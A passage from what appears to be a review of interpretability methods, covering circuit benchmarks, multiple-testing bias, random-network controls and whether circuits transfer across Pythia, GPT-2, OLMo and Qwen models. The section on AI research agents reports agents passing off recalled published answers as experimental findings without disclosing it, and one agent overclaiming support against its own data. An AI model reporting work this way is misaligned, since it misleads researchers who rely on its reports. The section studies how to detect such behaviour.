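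The difference that the logit lens shows between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo comes largely from the method, but it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the two families work differently. Under the logit lens, GPT-2 appears to refine its prediction gradually, while GPT-Neo appears to form one only near the end. A benchmark that tests whether findings transfer can lead to the same mistake whenever its method suits one model better than another.

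The tuned lens's corrections are specific to one model, so a researcher has to train a new set for each family. Closely related models may be able to share a lens. Vicuna 13B, for example, is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself.

Similarly, image recognition researchers had tuned the settings for feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet. This method generates an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. To compare models fairly, Zimmermann and colleagues had to write a procedure that chose the most important settings for each model. They left vision transformers out of this part of the study because there was no generally accepted way to generate such images for them. These settings can't explain why GoogLeNet ranked first among the 835 models, because the program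 scored those models using photographs instead of generated images.

### Why circuit methods start with GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is an obvious test model for circuit-finding methods because its IOI circuit is known, and this too can tie a method to one model. Seth and colleagues describe CircuitKIT, a software library that contains thirteen circuit-finding algorithms. They had tested six on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. They compared the six directly on GPT-2 Small, partly because of its known circuit and partly because it was the only scale at which all six fitted comfortably in memory.

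Testing methods against a known answer may favour some over others. Three of the six algorithms use gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Their top-ranked components included 9 or 10 of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues took from the published circuit. A fourth algorithm, CD-T, which traces how much each component contributes to the prediction, found none of these heads. Yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 out of 1 on two measures of how well it preserved the model's behaviour. CD-T had mostly selected feed-forward networks, which are not on the list of 15 heads.

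If a benchmark counted only overlap with the published circuit, CD-T would score zero. It is unclear whether that score would be fair. The published circuit was itself largely a product of patching, so methods that imitate patching have an advantage in reproducing it. But a set of components can preserve a behaviour without explaining well how the model normally produces it. Developers who tune a new algorithm until it finds the familiar heads will not notice the problem, because they test the algorithm on the same model that the target circuit came from.

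Still, at least one algorithm that works on GPT-2 Small runs well elsewhere. Seth and colleagues applied EAP-IG, one of the gradient methods, to six families without changing anything but the model's name. They scored each circuit in two ways. The patching score replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, and the ablation score sets everything outside it to zero. On both, as on Rai and colleagues' faithfulness score, 1 means a full match with the model's behaviour, but 0 here stands for the full model's result on the contrasting prompt. The results for IOI were:

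| Model | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GPT-2 Small does not score best in either column, so these figures give no sign that EAP-IG suits it unusually well. They do show how much the result depends on the measure, since the method transfers to all six models by the patching score but does badly on Gemma by the ablation score. Seth and colleagues attribute the spread to ablation's known sensitivity to whatever replaces the missing activations. The logit lens had a similar weakness, since it also replaced with zero contributions that may be far from zero on average. A replacement that does little harm in one model family can push activations in another far outside their normal range, and the score then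 reflects the intervention as much as the circuit.

### Twenty tests on one model

The last source of bias is repeated testing, which would produce false positives even if the model were typical and the methods fair. When there is no effect, a statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If researchers run 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. With 100 tests, it is over 99%.

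Researchers who run many tests in one paper usually know to correct for multiple testing, for instance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Correcting is harder when the tests are spread over many papers. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two tests on one dataset, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. A researcher who runs both will lower the threshold to 0.025 and report one positive finding. If two researchers run one test each, both will use 0.05, and the literature will gain two positive findings from the same data.

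They argue that neither the time between the tests nor the change of researcher justifies the more lenient threshold. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the correction by waiting before the next test or by asking colleagues to run one test each. Their rule of thumb is that tests that would need a joint correction if one person ran them together also need it when different people run them years apart.

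Thompson and colleagues compare several ways of correcting for earlier tests. The simplest, α-debt, divides the threshold by the test's place in the sequence, so the second test needs a p-value below 0.025 and the twentieth one below 0.0025. This slows the growth of false positives but doesn't stop it, since earlier results keep their more lenient thresholds. A stricter method, α-spending, starts with a total allowance of 5% and gives each test half of what remains. It keeps the overall error rate below 5%, but the threshold falls to about 0.00005 by the tenth test, so later researchers will miss many real effects. Both methods require a record of every earlier test, and no such record exists for GPT-2 Small.

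Publication makes the bias worse because positive results are more likely to be published. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas about a model, of which 10 are true, and their tests detect a true effect 80% of the time. They will find 8 of the true effects and get false positives on 4 or 5 of the other 90 ideas. If they publish only the positive results, more than a third of the published findings will be false, and readers won't see the 87 or so tests that found nothing.

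The analogy between a dataset and a model is imperfect because a dataset of brain scans is fixed, whereas a researcher can easily write new prompts for GPT-2 Small. An effect that appeared by chance in one set of prompts should disappear in a new set. But new prompts don't help when an effect is real in GPT-2 Small and resulted from an accident of its training. Every paper on GPT-2 Small studies a model with that same accident, which is one reason why many papers on one model are not independent replications.

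Tests on the same model are also unlikely to be independent, although the 64% figure assumes they are. Tests that rely on the same unusual feature of the model will tend to go wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong, but when errors occur, several may occur at once and seem to confirm each other. Later researchers choose what to test after reading earlier results, and an AI research agent that has memorised those results can do the same without disclosing it.

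It is uncertain how much harm reuse does in practice. *OpenML*, a review of ten years of research on a platform for sharing machine-learning datasets and experiments, warns that repeated use could lead researchers to fit their methods to a dataset's peculiarities, though its authors know of no documented case. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* raises the same worry about brain recordings, where 43 of the 95 papers in its sample analysed the same dataset. It also acknowledges that its data do not directly show harm from reuse.

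Prediction benchmarks might be more reliable than feared because their test sets are large. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance typically moves a classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point or less, so even the luckiest of many equally good classifiers will gain only a point or two. Using thousands of prompts similarly protects interpretability studies, but only against errors about the model they study.

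### Testing the method on a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A type of analysis common at the time found apparent responses in parts of the brain because it did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. Earlier studies had found that probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

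The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network and check whether the trained one does clearly better. If B is the number of randomized copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for a test at the 5% level. Under α-debt, the threshold for the twentieth test on a model is 0.0025, so that test would need at least 399 copies.

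The paper tests this on probes, using 100 randomized copies in each experiment. In the first experiment, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. It did much better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than probes on the randomized copies at any layer. A typical study might have reported the better-than-guessing accuracy as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. Random layers still pass on a good deal of information about which words are in the text, which a probe can use to predict sentiment.

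For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. That figure fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through randomized layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomized ones, and by the end of the network the difference was well beyond chance. Pythia's trained layers therefore seem to add some information about location, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

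Besides randomizing all the weights, researchers can randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels the probe has to learn, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have done as well by chance, while using an early checkpoint tests whether the structure appeared only later in training. Several of these controls need no retraining and very little computing power, so limited resources are a weak reason to leave them out.

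Such controls detect methods that find structure everywhere, and they would be useful for every model in a benchmark. They help less with the other problems. The paper emphasises that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, so all of them could pass a comparison with randomized copies. The controls also can't detect that researchers chose a model that is unusually easy to interpret, or that a mechanism arose by accident in one training run. If GPT-2 Small has a circuit that no other transformer shares, that circuit will still pass a comparison with random versions of GPT-2 Small, and researchers will discover that it doesn't generalize only by looking for it in another trained model.

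## AI research agents that already know the published answers

Checking whether a finding holds in a second trained model takes many experiments, and researchers have begun to use research agents for this work. These are AI systems that design and run interpretability experiments on another model. They introduce a new bias, because the language model behind the agent may have been trained on papers about the model it is examining. If the agent reports that head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small copies names, it may have measured this or reproduced it from those papers. In a new model, the same knowledge could lead it to report the familiar circuit where a different one exists, and the finding would wrongly seem to transfer.

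### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues published *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a study of how to grade such systems. They built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the components of six circuits from earlier papers. Three were GPT-2 Small's circuits for IOI, acronyms and comparing years. The others were GPT-2 XL's circuit for a task about the colours of objects, Pythia-160M's circuit for IOI, and a circuit in Meta's LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box.

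The agent examined one component at a time. It started with example prompts, the position in the text to look at, and first results from the logit lens and the component's attention pattern. In each round it analysed the latest results, proposed two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to tell them apart, often on prompts it had written itself. Its instructions required activation patching before any causal conclusion. When it considered a hypothesis proved, it wrote a short description of the component. A final step grouped the components by function.

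In one run on head 9.9, the agent saw that the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. It then replaced "gave" with other verbs, reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head picks out the human recipient of an action, which is close to the published account.

For comparison, a one-shot system had to explain each component without running follow-up experiments or revising its hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the explanations by comparing them with those in the original papers, and the agent appeared competitive with the human experts.

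This way of grading assumes that the experts were right. The paper on box tracking grouped together 40 heads that supposedly fetch the correct object. Haklay and colleagues re-examined these heads on 500 examples and found that head 14.13 attended most to the correct object in only 2% of them. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of them. An agent that measured these heads carefully and disagreed with the paper could therefore score lower than one that remembered the paper's answer.

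### What Claude knew before it ran anything

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit, giving it only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access. Claude correctly listed the three main Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads by layer and number. It also listed the three Duplicate Token Heads on the researchers' reference list, plus two that were not on it. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but less accurately. It named head 7.6 as an S-Inhibition Head, contrary to the published circuit, and attributed the work to an Anthropic paper with a different title.

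Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of the explanations avoided the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system once described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes in reproducing the published account, even though Claude could largely recite it. Original wording and mistakes are therefore poor evidence that an agent drew its conclusions from its experiments.

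The result for the box-tracking circuit was different. Claude said every time that it did not recognise the task, and it could not list the heads. Yet it often outlined an algorithm much like the published one, in which the model links each object to its box, uses the question to find the right box and copies the object to the end. Claude was making an informed guess about what any circuit for the task would probably have to do. It was much less successful at guessing the location. It suggested that retrieval happens in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 Small, but the published fetching heads are in layers 14 to 29 of LLaMA-7B. Guessing is therefore especially likely to succeed on a test where the agent is given a component and only has to state its function.

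Using a less studied model makes it harder for an agent to recall the published answer, but does much less to prevent guessing. Like the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the published one in Pythia-160M has Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads, but mostly under different head numbers. Head 10.7 is a Name Mover in Pythia-160M but a Negative Name Mover in GPT-2 Small, where it makes the model less likely to output the name it attends to. An agent that recited the GPT-2 Small list would get this head's effect backwards. But an agent that expects the same roles in every transformer could still do well by assigning each head the role that fits best. To make guessing harder, researchers need an unfamiliar task, or a model that solves a familiar task in an unexpected way.

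### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether the agent used its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of every tool it could call. They mixed the true output with a randomly permuted copy of it:

result = (1 − α) × true output + α × permuted output

For the logit lens, for example, permuting the output assigns its probabilities to random tokens. Both systems were run on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small with α at 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1, three times at each level. Accuracy changed little up to an α of 0.7 and fell sharply above it.

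The drop in scores shows that the systems relied on the evidence to some extent. At α = 1 the tools return only scrambled results, which would not have lowered the score of a system that answered purely from memory.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, the name keeps 0.27 and some random token receives about 0.63. This would be misleading on a single prompt, but over several prompts the random token would change while the right name stayed in second place. An agent could recover the pattern this way without knowing the circuit, or it could fill the gaps from memory, and its accuracy would be the same. The agent may also use memory when the data are clean, even though its accuracy drops at higher noise, since a model may need some evidence of name copying before it recalls the rest.

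An agent may also ignore evidence that contradicts the published result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked the code and conclusions of research agents, including one that tried to replicate the IOI study. That agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's lead for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. The agent still concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the published conclusion. That is plausible, but general optimism could explain both this case and the similar overclaiming they found on a question with no published answer, where ablating the agent's circuit did less damage than ablating random components.

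### Reversing the evidence

Changing the data to support a different answer is a better way to tell memory from analysis than adding noise. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this for 18 questions about single-cell biology. They edited each dataset either to remove the evidence for the right answer or to make the evidence favour another option. Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was missing and also followed it when it favoured another option.

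Removing the evidence and reversing it help to show how an agent reached a correct answer. If the agent keeps its answer when the evidence is removed but changes it when the evidence is reversed, it has probably ruled out the other options. If it keeps its answer in both cases, it has probably recalled it. Each pattern accounted for roughly a fifth of the correct answers. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless identifiers. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could already analyse the data, but familiar names seem to have biased them towards what they already believed.

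A similar test would be easy to run in interpretability, using head numbers in place of gene names. Because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, a benchmark could shuffle the heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small before giving the model to the agent. The model would behave identically, but the published list of heads would be mostly wrong. An agent that still called head 9.9 a Name Mover without evidence would be reciting the published answer. The shuffle keeps each head in its original layer, though, and an agent could still remember which roles to look for.

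In another field, agents did much better on a test of this kind. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) simulated real laboratories and changed the true cause of a problem while keeping the task description word for word the same. The agent's conclusion followed the new cause in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. Agents had little to gain from memory on these tasks. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the source's conclusion for none of the 52 tasks, although they came from public records. Many of those records are obscure laboratory notebooks, whereas papers and tutorials have repeated the head numbers of the IOI circuit for years. The problem of recall is probably worst for the heavily studied models that researchers would find most convenient to use.

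### Swapping heads instead of comparing answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to grade an agent's grouping of heads without any published explanation. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's output. They make two separate replacements for each pair, one of the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and one of the weights that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average effect:

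distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move after each swap. A silhouette score then checks whether heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means tighter groups. Using 40 examples per task, Haklay and colleagues obtained these scores for five of the circuits:

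| Circuit | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot system (mean) | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 XL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Box tracking, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones in every case, so the score picks up real structure. Its agreement with the older grading method varies. The rank correlation between a run's silhouette score and its match with the published groups was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M. The best runs on acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published groups. They may have found a better grouping, or the score may reward something other than shared function.

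Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it grades the groups without checking the descriptions the agent attaches to them. Other heads could also compensate for a swap, which could hide its effect and make two different heads look alike. Most importantly for this problem, the score doesn't detect whether an agent relied on memory. An agent that just recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, far above the average score of the agent that ran experiments.

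### Checking recall before the experiment

Before running a benchmark with research agents, its designers should ask each agent, without tools, what it knows about the model and the circuit. They should repeat the question because answers vary from run to run. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) counts a published formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts match it, and the same rule would work for a list of heads and their roles. The designers should also test the judge model this way.

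An agent's failure to recall a paper is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that five models recognised none of ten recent papers when asked, but warns that such questions cannot detect latent or paraphrased memory. The questions also miss informed guessing, as Claude's answer on box tracking showed. The benchmark therefore needs a second baseline, in which the agent sees the usual prompts and examples but must answer without running experiments. *ReplicationBench* (2025) does this for astrophysics by preventing the agent from executing code. The gain over that baseline is more informative than the raw score. For Zhang and Li's Claude agents, the gain was 12 of the 95 percentage points scored.

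Even tools that seem sophisticated can fail to improve an agent's predictions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to keep agents from recalling answers by using 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs and leaving out two IOI tasks. Agents could still guess, however. On 31 of the tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code identified the overall task as accurately as a purpose-built agent that had to test its hypotheses, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 4 cases, it inferred the task from the examples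 without loading the model.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the agents' models. Human raters accepted 8 of 10 component descriptions from an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 from one based on GPT-5.4 and 1 from one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents are unlikely to have succeeded by recalling the published circuit, but knowledge of how transformers do arithmetic could still have helped them.

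Benchmarks should therefore prefer models and circuits on which nothing had been published when the agent's training data ended. Relying on dates is imperfect, however. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, notes that reported cutoffs are approximate and that nobody outside the developers knows what the training data contain. Agents with web access can also find the answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of 100 sampled medical questions. Even without web access, a newer agent may know a benchmark's answers if they were public when its model was trained. The recall check therefore has to be repeated for every new agent, including on circuits that earlier agents did not know.

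## Whether circuits carry over between training runs, sizes and families

Even a circuit carefully measured in one model may be missing from another. How much of it reappears should depend on how closely related the two models are. The most closely related models share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Models of different sizes from one family are less alike, and models from different developers usually differ in almost everything. Much of the evidence on seeds and sizes comes from Pythia.

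### The same recipe with a different seed

Trott tested a very simple component, the attention head that looks back at the previous token. Nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M gave 36 models, and Trott ran every one at 16 checkpoints on ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

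where A_h(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from token i to token j. A head's attention from any one token adds up to 1, so a score of 0.7 means that on average 70% of it went to the token just before.

Trott followed the highest score of any head in each model through training. In all four sizes, it rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, when the model had read about 2 billion tokens. The curves had a mean correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will correlate to some extent, but if one model's score jumped from 0 to 1 at step 1,000 and another's at the next of the 16 checkpoints, the correlation would be only 0.86. The agreement in timing is therefore real, although it can't be more precise than the checkpoints allow, and Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000.

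The heads' position varied much more. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the heads showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency beyond that. Trott measured only where heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show whether a head that attends to the previous token contributes to the model's predictions.

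In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for a task with more linguistic content. They studied ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which is an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb", and looked for heads that attend from the noun to the adjective. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

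This is weaker support for Trott's result than it seems. Both studies used the same nine seeds, and the adjective always came directly before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would score well on either test. One of the two main heads in the standard release of Pythia-14M largely does this. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mostly to "of".

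They went further than Trott by testing whether the heads matter. They zeroed the weights that control where a head attends, then checked how well the model's representations still matched human judgements of which uses of a word are related. In the standard Pythia-14M, disabling the two main heads, singly or together, lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the intact model's score. But they ran this ablation only on the standard releases, so we know that the other seeds have similar attention patterns but not whether those patterns have the same effect.

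*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* covers many more training runs, using small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Each configuration with two, four or eight layers was trained with 50 seeds, and each version of GPT-2 Small's 12-layer design with five. To compare two runs, the paper matched each head in one with the head in the same layer of the other whose attention patterns were most similar on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

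The least stable layer in the 8-layer and 12-layer models was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. In GPT-2 Small, that range includes the S-Inhibition Heads of the IOI circuit. The study compared attention patterns without testing any particular task, so it doesn't show whether a retrained GPT-2 Small would have such heads. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to be the ones whose removal hurt predictions most, though the correlations were small and noisy. If this pattern is real, researchers can't dismiss the variation as limited to heads that do nothing.

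How much the heads varied also depended on the training recipe. Half of the comparison used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and half used AdamW, a version that steadily shrinks the weights. AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the deeper models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. A result about seeds from one family may therefore overstate or understate stability in another. The residual stream was more stable than the heads with both algorithms, which suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar representations. But the study used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

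### The same family at another size

In the main study of size, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their tasks were IOI, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model and checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to rank the connections between components and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

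The components behind IOI appeared at similar points in training across model sizes. Name Mover Heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time, formed soon after 2 billion in most models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported a similar range for models outside the Pythia family, so this timing may not be specific to Pythia.

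Individual heads were less stable. Some stopped performing their function later in training, but the model's performance stayed the same because other heads began performing it. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the overall algorithm stayed the same despite these changes, and that the algorithm and the types of head tended to recur across model sizes. Larger models' circuits generally had more components.

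Tigges and colleagues risked some circularity by scoring heads with measures designed for types that researchers had already described, which makes familiar types easier to find than new ones. They reduced this risk by using patching to confirm that the heads played their expected parts in the Pythia circuits, but found that copy suppression heads had the opposite effect from the one in GPT-2 Small. These heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier and that the model is already inclined to predict. In GPT-2 Small, they hurt performance by lowering the right name's score, whereas in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's score, which helps. Researchers who claim that copy suppression heads transfer therefore need to specify whether they mean what the heads do or how they affect the answer.

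*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the view that roles are stable across model sizes, at least for copying. In Pythia-1B, the circuits for common and rare words shared a core of components that included every induction head. In Pythia-410M, the shared core included seven of the eight induction heads. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, heads with the induction attention pattern were significantly more common in the core than outside it.

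Size made more of a difference on the ambiguity task. Several heads in Pythia-410M kept attending to the adjective in "friendly sort of lamb", and some also attended to the relevant word when it was a verb or another noun. No head in Pythia-14M did all of this. Yet ablating the best heads affected Pythia-410M about 30 times less than Pythia-14M. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads overlap in function, whereas the smaller model has only 24. Both models have heads that "attend to the disambiguating word", but Pythia-410M's do so more generally, and the model doesn't depend on any single one of them.

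### One task in three families

Differences between families can be much larger, as Sun and Toneva's comparison of Pythia and GPT-2 on IOI suggested. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) examined which kinds of head are responsible, using three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each have 64 small feed-forward networks and send each token through eight of them.

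Xu selected heads by where they attend. Heads with the Name Mover pattern, for example, attend from the end of the sentence to the name that occurs once, while those with the S-Inhibition pattern attend to the repeated name. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their average and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. As a control, Xu removed ten random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers. Before any ablation, the models were right on 90%, 88% and 59% of the prompts. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the average for the random groups in parentheses where Xu reports it:

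| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name Mover pattern | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-Inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

The most important kind of head is different in each model, although all three models have heads with all of these attention patterns. Pythia 1B has the most sharply focused Name Mover pattern of the three, but removing its Name Mover heads slightly improved its answers. Studies that compare only attention, including Trott's, could therefore miss cases where heads look alike in two models but matter in only one.

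Xu concludes that the method carries over between families but the circuit does not. The evidence against the circuit carrying over is less clear than the table suggests. Ablating Pythia 1B's Name Movers was harmless, but this is weak evidence that they do nothing, because other heads may compensate, as they do in GPT-2 Small. Removing them together with the S-Inhibition group moved the correct name's average lead over the wrong one from 4.00 to −0.47 logits. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition group did not change the top prediction but cut the lead from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contribute in all three models, although the models differ in how much they rely on them and in what happens without them.

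Xu also tested three other tasks and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had both the same most important kind of head and a similar effect from removing it. One pair could count as an exception, depending on how similar the effects have to be. On prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and removing them reduced performance by 32 and 38 points respectively.

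Xu reports that GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts, and concludes that it cannot do the task. Wang and colleagues found 99.3% for the same model. The two sets of prompts look very similar, and Xu does not explain the gap. All three of Xu's main models scored above 99%, so the problem may be limited to GPT-2 Small, but somebody should find its cause before relying on the other figures.

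### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

If circuits differ between families, it would help to know which design choice is responsible. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, proposes grouped-query attention, which is now very common.

An attention head uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the tokens' values. Every head in standard multi-head attention computes its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention every head has its own queries but several heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. In a layer with h query heads and k key-value heads, each key-value head serves r = h/k query heads. Developers use this design to save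 memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text.

Pythia uses multi-head attention and Qwen2.5 uses the grouped kind. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer, so r is 6. Venkatesh compared three sizes of each family on IOI, on repeated sequences of random tokens, which test induction, and on facts such as the capital of France. The measure was how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of the model's performance:

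| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts each model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all three models in the family know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, it took 22 ablations in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5 for induction, and 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5 for the shared facts. Venkatesh concludes that architecture predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to interpret than researchers fear.

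However, these counts are not directly comparable, because ablating a key-value head removes every query head that depends on it. One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes six query heads, half of the layer, while one in Pythia-1.4B removes a single head out of 16. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B can therefore remove up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. As a share of the total, that is up to 11% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 56 key-value heads and 6% of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads, so the induction result could even be reversed. This difference can't explain the gap for facts, since 1 of 56 is still a much smaller share than 50 of 384.

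But the comparison on facts also has problems. The "shared" facts are shared only within a family, so Venkatesh tested Pythia on 84 facts and Qwen2.5 on a different set of 230. Pythia's prompts were sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5's were in a question-and-answer format. The choice of facts matters, because Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the shared facts and only 4 on the larger set of facts it knew. That difference is bigger than the one between Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on the facts each model knew.

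The single decisive head may also not be part of a circuit for facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, it is in layer 0, the first layer, where attention heads do early processing that all later layers depend on. Ablating it in the 1.5B model reduced accuracy on facts to 1.7%, and the most damaging ablation for IOI in that model involved the same key-value head. Because the two tasks are so different, a component vital to both is more likely to do general processing than to be where the model recalls capitals.

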